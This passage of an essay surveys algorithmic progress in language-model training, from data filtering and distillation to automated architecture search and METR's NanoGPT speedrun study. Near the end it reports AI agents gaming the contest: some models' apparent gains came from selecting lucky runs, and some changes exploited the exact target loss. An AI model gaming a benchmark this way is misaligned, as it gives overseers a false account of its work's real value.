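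Their final model had 7 billion parameters, was trained on 2.6 trillion tokens and scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much compute to train. That ratio overstates the saving from filtering, because Meta trained its small model on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, by which point extra text adds little. The new model was also weaker at code and mathematics. In a fairer comparison, a model trained on 138 billion tokens of the new data outscored one of the same size trained on 276 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, another filtered dataset. This suggests that the new data at least halves the compute needed at that model size.

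### Filters become less useful with more compute

The rankings in *DataComp-LM* changed little as the models grew, but each run had enough filtered text to avoid much repetition. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied training with plentiful compute and scarce text. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text for as long as that was useful.

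For a model with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text was worse than four of the five filtered versions and seemed unlikely ever to catch up. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text beat all five after enough training. A filter discards some useful text, and a model learns less each time it repeats the remainder. A large model can apparently learn from the poor text without losing what it learned from the good text.

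Even very bad text can help. The researchers added new documents with their words in random order. After about 11 billion tokens of training, most of these additions improved the 330-million-parameter model. The shuffled documents still show which words tend to appear together, such as "France" and "Paris".

Training on unfiltered text takes much more compute to outperform training on filtered text when the pool is larger. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token pool, but ten passes through a 10-billion-token one. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated to a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl and estimated that training on all of it would outperform training on text selected by RefinedWeb's filters at around 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10^26 FLOP they cite for the largest current runs. The prediction is uncertain because the full pool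 is 24,000 times the size of the largest they tested.

So filtering probably still saves compute for the largest developers. For example, *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion tokens did better when the text was filtered than when it was selected at random. But the saving should shrink as compute grows, whereas the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increased. The 12× gain from data at 10^19 FLOP may therefore be much smaller in a frontier run, unless other kinds of data make up for it.

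### Text written by other models

Another kind is synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for training. For example, a model can rephrase a web page or produce thousands of mathematics problems with solutions. Using a stronger model to write text for a weaker one is a form of distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the performance of the original BERT model with 40% fewer parameters. According to Epoch AI, training DistilBERT took 3% as much compute as training BERT. But DistilBERT required BERT to be trained first, so the total for both models was 103% of the original compute.

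A hypothetical example shows how much compute the usual figures can leave out. A model with 400 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens, and a model with 8 billion parameters trains on them. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token and training takes about six, so writing the tokens uses about 17 times as much compute as training on them.

| Step | Compute |
|---|---|
| Train the large model on 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
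| Write a trillion tokens with it | 8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Train the small model on them | 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP |

Suppose another small model needs 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to reach the same score with ordinary web text. Published figures usually include only the last row, so the gain appears to be 10×. If we add the compute used to write the text, distillation takes more compute than ordinary training. But if 20 small models train on the same text, the compute per model falls to about 8.8 × 10^22 FLOP, and the gain is more than 5×. This still leaves out the compute used to train the large model.

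Distillation does little to advance the frontier. Epoch AI notes that if the best existing model took 10^25 FLOP to train, distilling it does not let a developer reach higher capabilities with another 10^25 FLOP.

Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality keeps falling. A commenter objected that distillation should give only a one-time gain, after which small models improve at the same rate as large ones. Byrnes replied that a better teacher produces a better student of the same size. A 40-billion-parameter student of a new model might match a 100-billion-parameter student of an older one, and would cost less to run. In that case, the continuing gain comes from improvements in the large models.

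It is also unclear whether synthetic data counts as data or as an algorithm. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from games it played against itself, and the same commenter considers this purely algorithmic progress because a better method generated the games.

### Learning from problems with checkable answers

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer. Developers make them by using reinforcement learning to train a model that can already predict text. The training problems have answers that a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass tests. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and the training procedure makes the successful ones more likely.

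Suppose two of eight attempts are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25. A simple version of the method weights each attempt by its score minus this average. The two right attempts get a weight of 0.75, which makes their tokens more probable, and the six wrong ones get −0.25, which makes theirs less probable. Nobody has to write the intermediate steps. If checking a result or trying another approach tends to produce right answers, the model will do so more often.

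If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Millidge therefore attributes the success of this training partly to better data, because earlier training had made models good enough to solve some of the problems. He still considers this method the main algorithmic advance of recent years.

### The gain from the first reasoning models

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, 2025) estimated how much extra pre-training would have given the same improvement as reasoning models did. Ho and Berg fitted a curve relating training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models. They used the curve to find the compute needed to match the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and divided it by the training compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. On GPQA Diamond, the ratio was about 9.

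They repeated this on two mathematics tests and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of around 10×. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the models' training compute. But the researchers had few models to fit, had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and ignored other improvements that developers made between the two.

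Users can turn off Claude 3.7's extended thinking, so the Claude models can be used to separate the effect of the training from that of longer thinking. The two contributed about equally. Since the gains multiply, a total of 10× would mean roughly 3.2× from each.

Longer thinking makes each answer more expensive. Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 without extended thinking, and extended thinking multiplied that by a further 10 to 20, implying 20 to 60 times as many tokens per answer. By comparison, a model with ten times the pre-training compute would cost only about 3.2 times as much to run per token, if its developer divided the compute between model size and training data as Hoffmann and colleagues advise.

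The gain also depends on the task. About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement. One was GeoBench, in which a model must guess where someone took a photograph. Performance in mathematics improved much more, perhaps because answers are easy to check and companies put more effort into it.

These figures describe only the first reasoning models. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, the compute for reasoning training grew about tenfold between o1 and its successor, o3. For GPT-5, according to a later Epoch AI newsletter, OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Post-training is therefore no longer a small addition to the compute budget. Anyone who compares models by pre-training compute alone would mistake the effect of this extra compute for better methods.

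According to Epoch AI's newsletter, in February 2026 there was still no reliable estimate of yearly progress in post-training, because companies had published too little about the compute it uses. The newsletter also cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement learning methods changed the slope of the training curves, so the amount of compute saved may depend on scale.

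### Why GPT-2 became 600 times cheaper

The cost of training a model to GPT-2's level fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5× a year. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, at a cost of about $43,000. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy reported that his program nanochat could train a better model in about three hours on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, for about $73 (figures quoted in Willison, 2026). The nanochat model scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on the 22 tests used in *DataComp-LM*.

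Byrnes suggested how this total might divide:

| Source of the saving | Factor over seven years | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 1.29× |
| Better learning algorithm | 5× | 1.26× |
| Optimisation for the hardware | 2.5× | 1.14× |
| Better data | 8× | 1.35× |
| Total | 600× | 2.5× |

The split is Byrnes's guess. Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend, a 30% yearly improvement in operations per dollar. The other three factors could take any values that multiply to 100. Byrnes says he did not check the details and has no experience training language models. He gives data a large share because GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat used FineWeb-Edu, a much more carefully selected collection of educational text.

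The experiment on Patel's website gives some support to Byrnes's guess. It found separate gains of 12× for data and 3.7× for models, fairly close to his 8× and 5×, and nanochat's run used a similar amount of compute, 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP. But the joint gain in the experiment was only about 15×, whereas Byrnes's two factors multiply to 40×.

Optimisation here means getting more useful work from the same chips, for example by moving less data or using less precise numbers. It can bring quick gains when the starting point is poor. According to *nanochat* (Willison, 2025), nanochat needed about 12 hours to beat GPT-2 at its release in October 2025. By January it needed three hours on the same kind of machine, because both the program's efficiency and its learning method had improved.

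Byrnes points out that these gains have a ceiling, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip's speed. The operation count on nanochat's project page implies that the January run reached about half of an H100's peak speed at the usual precision. Better use of the chip could therefore at most double the speed again, unless the program switched to less precise numbers.

### Tenfold since 2018, or fourfold every year

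For language models, Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised efficiency by about 10× since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. The estimate excludes the transformer itself and Chinchilla's correction to the balance between parameters and data. He allows 2× to 3× for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5× for the smaller changes that the MIT team examined, and about 2× for everything the team left out.

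His figure had been 3× to 5× until commenters objected. One listed more than a dozen methods from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that the MIT team had not tested. The allowance for mixture-of-experts models may also be too low. If these models save 7× in compute, as Tian and colleagues found, the same calculation gives about 20×.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a much higher figure in January 2025, guessing that the gain was about 4× a year. He published no calculation for this guess. He wrote that his team had estimated a gain of 1.68× a year in 2020 and that progress had probably sped up significantly since. The 2020 estimate is equivalent to a halving time of 16 months, the figure that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers.

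A gain of 4× every year for seven years would total about 16,000×. Byrnes considers that total absurd and thinks Amodei's description implies at least 3,000×. Amodei writes that companies occasionally find improvements worth about 10×, and three of those alone would give 1,000×. But Amodei gave 4× only as the current rate. Five years at 1.68× followed by two at 4× would total about 210×, still far above Byrnes's figure of 10×.

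Part of the remaining gap comes from what Amodei and Byrnes each count. Amodei uses the term "compute multiplier" for anything that gives the same result for less money, including a better architecture or a more efficient way of running the model on its chips. Byrnes puts efficient use of chips in a separate category. It is unclear whether Amodei includes better data.

Byrnes also suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' speed and then buys twice as many chips. Communication between them becomes harder, and the share falls to 40%. The company's engineers fix the problem and bring the share back to 60%, which looks like a 1.5× improvement. Useful compute has only doubled overall, but anyone who multiplies the doubling in chips by the 1.5× will conclude that it has tripled.

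At large companies, much of this work may only keep efficiency from falling. A commenter on Byrnes's essay listed published training runs from 2019 to 2025 that used 30% to 55% of their chips' peak speed, with no steady rise.

The nanochat figures roughly show how much the definition matters. With Byrnes's split, the learning algorithm alone improved 1.26× a year. Adding optimisation and data raises this to 1.9×, and adding cheaper hardware raises it to 2.5×. A broader definition closes only part of the gap to 4×. Amodei may know of unpublished methods, or of gains that appear only in runs much larger than nanochat's. His guess could also be too high.

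## How long past innovations took and what they cost to find

A yearly rate of progress averages over many separate discoveries, so it doesn't show how long any one of them took or how much compute researchers used to find it. Both matter in judging whether automated research could bring the next large improvement sooner.

### What "time between breakthroughs" can mean

How long an innovation took can be measured over several intervals. The gap between ideas is the time from one major idea to the next. The time to demonstration is the time from a proposal to the first result that convinces other researchers, and the time to adoption is the time from that result to wide use. For the transformer, the time to demonstration was zero, because Vaswani and colleagues proposed and demonstrated it in the same paper. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the LSTM in 1997, but its best-known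 success in translation came 17 years later.

The table covers seven innovations in language modelling. The proposal dates are those of the original papers, while the other dates depend on judgement.

| Innovation | Proposal | Convincing result with language | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1997 | 2014 | 2016 |
| Attention | September 2014 | September 2014 | 2016 |
| Sparse mixture of experts | January 2017 | January 2017 | 2024 |
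| Transformer | June 2017 | June 2017 | 2018–2019 |
| Learning from human feedback | June 2017 | 2020 | Late 2022 |
| Chinchilla's balance of size and data | March 2022 | March 2022 | 2023 |
| Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning | Unclear | September 2024 | 2025 |

In learning from human feedback, people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers first used it on games and simulated robots, then on text summaries, and it reached the public with ChatGPT in 2022. The last row has no clear proposal date because reinforcement learning is decades old. OpenAI's o1, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) calls the first reasoning model, came out in September 2024.

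Other dates would be just as reasonable. LSTMs won handwriting recognition contests in 2009, and counting those wins as the first demonstration would shorten the time to demonstration to 12 years. Mixtures of experts go back to 1991 if we include versions that ran every expert on every input, which saved no computation.

### Missing ideas, compute and engineering

Slow computers probably delayed the LSTM's success. The 2014 translation system took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and a machine doing a billion operations a second, which was fast for a desktop computer in 1997, would have needed about 1,300 years. But the original design also lacked the forget gate, which researchers added around 2000, and there was much less digital text to learn from. The dates alone don't show which of these three limits mattered most.

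Researchers lacked the idea for the transformer, not the compute to test it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the experiments in the original transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs. The 2014 LSTM system used about as much, so researchers could have tested a transformer nearly three years earlier.

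Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla paper corrected the mistaken advice of Kaplan and colleagues after 26 months. The work used about 10^23 FLOP, roughly a third of what GPT-3 had taken, and few organisations had access to that much compute. But part of the mistake came from errors in method, such as leaving some parameters out of the count, and someone could have corrected these without more compute.

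Engineering problems seem to be the main reason sparse mixtures of experts took so long to be adopted. In August 2024, DeepSeek was still publishing new ways to spread work evenly across the experts. Doubts about whether the gains would last in larger models may also have slowed adoption. The length of the delay is unclear, because companies with closed models may have used the method earlier without saying so.

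Reasoning training and learning from human feedback may have needed better models to start from. Epoch AI argues in its newsletter that both would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, even if someone had already thought of them. This is a judgement, not an experimental finding, and OpenAI's InstructGPT results are evidence against it in the case of human feedback. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, slightly smaller than the largest GPT-2, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. However, the small model had learned from far more text than GPT-2, so better initial training may still have been necessary.

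### Why the dates do not give a trend

With so few cases, whether the gap between major ideas shrank or grew depends on which ideas are counted. It shrank from 20 years to 7 if they are the LSTM, the transformer and reasoning models, but grew from less than 3 years to 7 if attention replaces the LSTM. Three of the seven proposals in the table appeared within six months of each other in 2017.

Any such list also leaves out recent ideas that have not yet been shown to work. Suppose researchers propose three important ideas every year, and these always take 1, 5 and 15 years to demonstrate. A historian writing in 2026 would know about all three ideas from 2000 and calculate an average delay of seven years. Only the two faster ideas from 2020 would have been demonstrated by then, giving an average of three years, and only the one-year idea from 2024. The average delay would seem to have fallen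 from seven years to one, even though the true average had stayed the same.

Dividing the history into broad periods has similar problems. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2012–2020 an age of research, 2020–2025 an age of scaling, and 2026 onward another age of research, give or take a few years. Yet the Chinchilla correction and the first reasoning models both came during his age of scaling. Ho and colleagues, who studied hundreds of models rather than a handful of ideas, also found no strong evidence that progress had sped up.

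### What 36 innovations cost

Barnett's study measures how much compute past discoveries took. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two open models with detailed technical reports, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and in three earlier models that they build on. Barnett then found the paper that introduced each innovation. An innovation's experiment compute is the total for all the models in that paper, including those that tested variants.

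Barnett also recorded hardware capacity, the number of operations per second the researchers' chips could do. Some innovations need many chips but very little computation. ZeRO, for example, splits the numbers a training run must store across many chips. The calculation stays the same, so its inventors could test it without training a whole model. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations.

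| Innovation | Year | Experiment compute | Trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits words into fragments | 2015 | 9 × 10^18 FLOP | 23 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 85 |
| ZeRO | 2019 | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 2,540 |
| Chinchilla's scaling law | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP | Unknown |
| DeepSeek's latent attention | 2024 | 1.56 × 10^23 FLOP | Unknown |
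| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP | Unknown |

Among innovations that took a meaningful amount of compute, the compute needed to develop one grew 2.53× a year (95% interval: 1.86× to 3.38×). Hardware capacity grew 2.14× a year, but computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3× a year, so researchers were also spending more. The largest training runs have grown faster still, at about 5× a year, so published experiments have become smaller relative to the leading models.

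Barnett also asked how many of these innovations would have been possible if a government had capped the compute researchers could use. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have allowed about half of the experiments. A cap of eight H100 GPUs would also have allowed about half, but Barnett knew the hardware for only 23 of the innovations, and most of those that used the most compute are missing. Barnett concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

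None of the eight innovations from 2024 in Barnett's list fit under the GPT-2 cap, compared with about 20 of the 28 earlier ones. Most of the eight came from DeepSeek and Meta, which had plenty of chips and may have used more compute than they needed. If the upward trend in compute continues to 2028, the median innovation that requires meaningful compute will take about 10^24 FLOP. Barnett thinks a cap at that level might slow progress, even though the largest models in 2025 used far more compute.

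The figures understate the resources researchers used, because they leave out unpublished failed attempts and often the later work that showed an idea still helped in large models. But researchers under a cap might have needed less than the figures suggest, because they could stop weak experiments sooner or run the same chips for longer. The study also excludes post-training and anything that companies with closed models kept private.

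### Good ideas that fail small tests

Counting the experiments that fit under a compute cap also assumes that researchers would recognise a good idea from a small experiment. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* points out that a method whose gain grows with scale may show only a modest gain in a small test, or even perform worse than the existing method. Limits on compute could therefore keep researchers from discovering improvements as well as from using them.

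Suppose a new architecture has a compute-equivalent gain of only 0.5× at 10^18 FLOP, so it needs twice as much compute as the old one. If the gain then grows as C^0.25, it changes like this:

| Compute used by the old method | Gain from the new method |
|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 0.5× |
| 10^19 FLOP | 0.9× |
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.6× |
| 10^22 FLOP | 5× |
| 10^24 FLOP | 16× |

A developer who tests ideas at 10^18 FLOP would reject this one. Adding a test at 10^19 FLOP would show the new method narrowing the gap, but it would still lose at both scales, and random variation between runs could hide the improvement. Testing at 10^22 FLOP would make the advantage obvious, but a compute budget that covers 10,000 tests at 10^18 FLOP would cover only one at that scale.

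DeepSeek came close to this situation with reasoning training. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company first tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, a mathematics competition. As their answers got longer, the models tended to repeat themselves instead of reasoning better. The method worked on models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters, so the company advised other researchers to test it on sufficiently large models.

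But size was not the only requirement. DeepSeek later applied the method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model already specialised in mathematics, and it solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists successes by other groups with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, although some of these had first learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers. The early failures may therefore have been due more to the particular starting models and training settings than to the models being too small. If DeepSeek had tested only its first two models, it could easily have abandoned a good method.

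### Ideas that failed when enlarged

Developers also describe the opposite mistake, in which an idea succeeds in small tests and fails later. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", as quoted by Epoch AI. OpenAI staff said in a talk about the same model that they had done several "very large de-risking runs", as quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. Barnett's figures would not include the cost of such tests.

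Sun's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* gives a more detailed example from the Chinese company MiniMax, which had built a hybrid of full and linear attention. Small versions of the hybrid matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at problems that required combining several pieces of information. The team created a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but didn't know whether the result would hold in a still larger model. MiniMax went back to full attention for M2, its next model.

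Part of the difficulty was measurement. Sun, who led M2's pre-training, writes that harder tasks take far more experiment compute to show a statistically clear difference between two designs. The training data also keeps changing, so an experiment run on last month's data might give the opposite result if repeated on today's. Some faults appeared only in later stages of training. An earlier hybrid, M1, had serious problems with numerical precision during reinforcement learning, which the team thought it should have caught sooner.

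Longer texts can expose weaknesses too, even when the models stay the same size. MiniMax also tried limiting some attention layers to nearby tokens. Raschka reports in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that this version and full attention both scored 99 on two retrieval tasks with 32,000 tokens. On a task with 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 90 and the limited version scored 72.

Work on cheaper attention continued after MiniMax's decision. Merrill and colleagues later found that their hybrid, which used a different kind of recurrent layer, did better than a transformer on long texts. MiniMax published its post about M2 in October 2025, and by May 2026 it was promoting a new sparse attention design, according to Hugging Face's *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026). MiniMax claimed that the design could generate text 15.6 times as fast when the input was a million tokens long.

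## What automated systems have discovered

Researchers began using computers to search for better model designs well before language models could write code. The early method, neural architecture search, has four parts. A search space defines the permitted designs. For example, if each of six layers can use one of four operations, the space contains 4^6, or 4,096, designs. A generator picks candidates from the space, a test trains each one briefly or at a small size to save compute, and a selection rule keeps the best as starting points for the next round.

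EfficientNet-b0, the image classifier that matched AlexNet with 44 times less compute, came from an automated search over network designs. In *The Evolved Transformer* (2019), So, Liang and Le applied this kind of search to translation. They started from the ordinary transformer and gave extra training only to candidates that did well early on. The winning design matched the larger of the two original transformers with 37.6% fewer parameters. Google used it in Meena, a 2020 chatbot, but most later language models have kept the ordinary design.

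Google researchers including So then searched for a transformer that needs less training to predict text well. Two changes produced most of the improvement in the one they found, *Primer* (2021). One squares the output of a simple function inside the feed-forward networks. The other adds a short convolution, which blends each token's query, key and value with those of the few tokens before it. The researchers reported a fourfold reduction in training compute for a model with 500 million parameters.

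Developers have mostly adopted pieces of these designs. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 models use Primer's squared ReLU function. SwiGLU, which Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use, contains a function that Google researchers found by automated search in 2017, although others had already proposed it under another name. Widely used models therefore contain some machine-found parts, but the known gains are small. In the MIT team's ablations, SwiGLU as a whole gave a gain of 1.17×.

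### ASI-Arch

A conventional search can only combine parts that people have put on its list. A language model can write any code, so it doesn't need a list. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, used this to build ASI-Arch, which tries to improve DeltaNet, the recurrent design that removes an old entry from its memory before writing a new one. Each round has five steps:

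1. A language model receives one of the ten best designs so far, four others for reference, and notes from research papers that seem relevant to earlier weaknesses. It writes a modified design and the code for it.
2. Automated checks reject proposals that are too similar to earlier ones or that let the model see later tokens.
3. The system trains a 20-million-parameter model on a billion tokens. It stops runs that are more than twice as slow as DeltaNet, and runs with a suspiciously low loss, which probably means that the model can see the answers.
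4. The system scores the design.
5. Another language model compares the result with those of related designs and records what seems to have helped.

The score is

fitness = ⅓ × (σ(loss improvement) + σ(benchmark improvement) + judge's rating)

where σ squeezes each improvement into a range from 0 to 1. The judge is a language model that rates qualities such as novelty and efficiency. As the designs improved, the first two terms levelled off and the judge's opinion mattered more. Xu and colleagues wanted this because it encourages variety, but it also means that the highest-scoring late designs were not necessarily the best at predicting text.

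The system tested many designs with little compute and a few with more. The last column is calculated using the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Stage | Designs trained | Parameters | Tokens | Compute per design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 1,773 | 20 million | 1 billion | 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP |
| Verification | About 150 | 340 million | 1 billion | 2 × 10^18 FLOP |
| Final test | 5 | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP |

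The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, half of them for exploration. In the first stage, 1,350 designs beat DeltaNet. In the second, Xu and colleagues called 105 designs state of the art. That is generous, since *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 designs, describes them only as surpassing the DeltaNet baseline.

### How much of the gain is real

The final test covered 14 benchmarks scored by accuracy, eight of which the system had also used during the search.

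| Model with 1.3 billion parameters | Eight search benchmarks | Six new benchmarks | All 14 | Perplexity on WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 | 17.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 | 16.84 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 | 16.66 |
| Best ASI-Arch design | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 | 15.77 |
| Average of the five ASI-Arch designs | 56.53 | 45.03 | 51.60 | 16.18 |

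The best design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, while the human-designed Mamba2 beat it by 0.34. But the best design's lead was 1.52 points on the benchmarks used in the search and only 0.25 on the new ones. Gaps this small can easily be noise. Scores on one of the new benchmarks move in steps of 0.83 points, which suggests it has only about 120 questions. Gated DeltaNet, a later refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below the original, and two of the 14 benchmarks account for the whole difference. The perplexity results are more convincing. The best design's perplexity was 7% lower than DeltaNet's, while Mamba2's was 2% lower.

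Picking winners from many tests also exaggerates their quality. If all 1,773 designs had been as good as DeltaNet, and their scores had varied randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the luckiest would still have looked about 3.4 points better. Training the selected designs again at larger sizes removes most of this error, because luck in one run doesn't carry over to the next. Reporting only the best of the five finalists reintroduces the error, so their average gain of 0.56 points is a fairer estimate of what the search found.

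The baselines are a bigger problem than noise. The five designs trained 18–32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 16 to 23 GB of memory, compared with DeltaNet's 11 GB. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the new designs got more chip time. With the same chip time, DeltaNet could have trained on more text. The final test also left out an ordinary transformer. The results therefore don't provide a compute-equivalent gain or show that the new designs would help a developer of leading models.

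Xu and colleagues also emphasise that the number of successful designs grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments. This is weaker evidence of progress than it sounds, because they counted designs that met a threshold, not improvements on the best design so far. A search that kept producing minor variations on one good design could show the same trend. They also had a language model trace where the ideas in the 105 designs came from, and it attributed 49% to human papers, 45% to earlier experiments and 7% to original thinking.

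### A smaller search with matched compute

A more recent project, *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026), made a fairer comparison. It used 16 agents, all running GPT-6 Astra, and gave each one a background in a different field, such as Bayesian filtering or streaming algorithms. The agents made only 80 proposals and trained 63 designs. Each design had about 150 million parameters and took roughly 100 times as much compute as an ASI-Arch exploration run. Designs that needed more compute per token were trained on fewer tokens, so every design used the same total compute.

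The best design adds a second, simpler memory to Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent successor to Gated DeltaNet. The new memory is a single vector that gives the same information to every query. When the model mispredicts a value, it corrects this vector first, then updates the main memory to correct the remaining error. An earlier version corrected the main memory first, which lowered perplexity but hurt retrieval. Another agent noticed this and reversed the order.

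At 1.3 billion parameters, the new design was modestly better than Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category. Its perplexity on WikiText was 15.74, compared with 16.05, and its average score on common-sense tests was 54.5, compared with 52.7. The older Gated DeltaNet scored 53.7 on those tests, so Gated DeltaNet-2's result may have been unusually poor. The search also seems to have partly overfitted to the quick retrieval test that the agents used. The small version of the design improved from 29 to 50 on that test, but only from 26 to 30 on the full test.

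Liu and colleagues then removed parts of the set-up to see which mattered. The full team's best design scored 1.04 on a scale where the baseline is 0. The best score was 0.54 without the different backgrounds and 0.56 without private notes from earlier rounds. These comparisons suggest that organisation matters, but repeating the searches could give quite different numbers.

Most of the time in searches like these goes to waiting for experiments. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a project that lasted about ten weeks. Training and queues for chips took roughly 90% of that time, so a faster agent could have shortened only the rest.

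### AlphaEvolve and Karpathy's overnight runs

Agents have also improved training code without changing the architecture much. Google's AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs, has Gemini models propose edits, and tests each result automatically. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve made an important kernel (a small program that carries out one operation on a chip) in Gemini's training 23% faster. Google reported that this shortened Gemini's training by about 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

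An automated system found this improvement, and a leading developer has used it to train its main models. It saved chip time by making the same calculation run faster, but it did not reduce training compute.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent edits the code for training a small language model, trains for about five minutes on one GPU and checks whether the loss has fallen. Over two days the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they reduced the time nanochat needs to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. Most adjusted settings, such as the constants in AdamW. Some changed only the random seed, which sets the model's starting numbers, so any gain from those was probably luck.

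AI agents found adjustments that Andrej Karpathy had missed in months of tuning the same code by hand. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he concluded that researchers should take themselves out of the loop wherever an objective measure exists. He doesn't expect agents to do as well where results are harder to measure.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

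An 11% gain is hard to judge without knowing how much effort a person would need to achieve it. One way to find out is to look at the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Between May 2024, when the contest began, and April 2026, participants set 82 records and reduced the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up. The optimiser Muon came from this contest and cut the time by 21% when it first appeared.

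METR (2026) estimated that the 82 records took about 1,650 hours of work. Two leading contributors told METR how long they spent on six of their records, and a language model estimated the hours for the rest. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed. In the first eight months, people mainly brought in existing techniques from elsewhere, so progress took little work. Since January 2025, each 1% reduction in time has taken about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. These figures are very uncertain and leave out earlier research that contributors drew on.

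METR then had six AI models work on the contest alone, starting from record 78, which takes about 86 seconds. Each model had a budget of $10,000 to cover its own operation and its experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their final programs, because the models had only selected lucky runs.

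METR compares agents with people by calculating an expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which both would make the same progress. For Opus 4.8 it was $3,300. Assuming human work costs $2,500 for each 1% of progress, a person would achieve about 1.3% with that money, as the agent did. With $10,000, the person would achieve about 4% and the agent about 1.5%. The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work, and would fall to $120 if a person needed only $1,000 for each 1%.

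The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' changes. He especially liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but called most of the other changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". He rejected some because they exploited the exact target loss, for example by stopping training as soon as the loss reached it. Counting only the acceptable changes, the gains were closer to 0.9% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5.

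These results may understate what agents can do. Record 78 already included some improvements made with AI, and 70–90% of most agents' spending went on experiments, many of them probably wasteful. METR also tested the agents without human help. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study did not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Easy gains and new ideas

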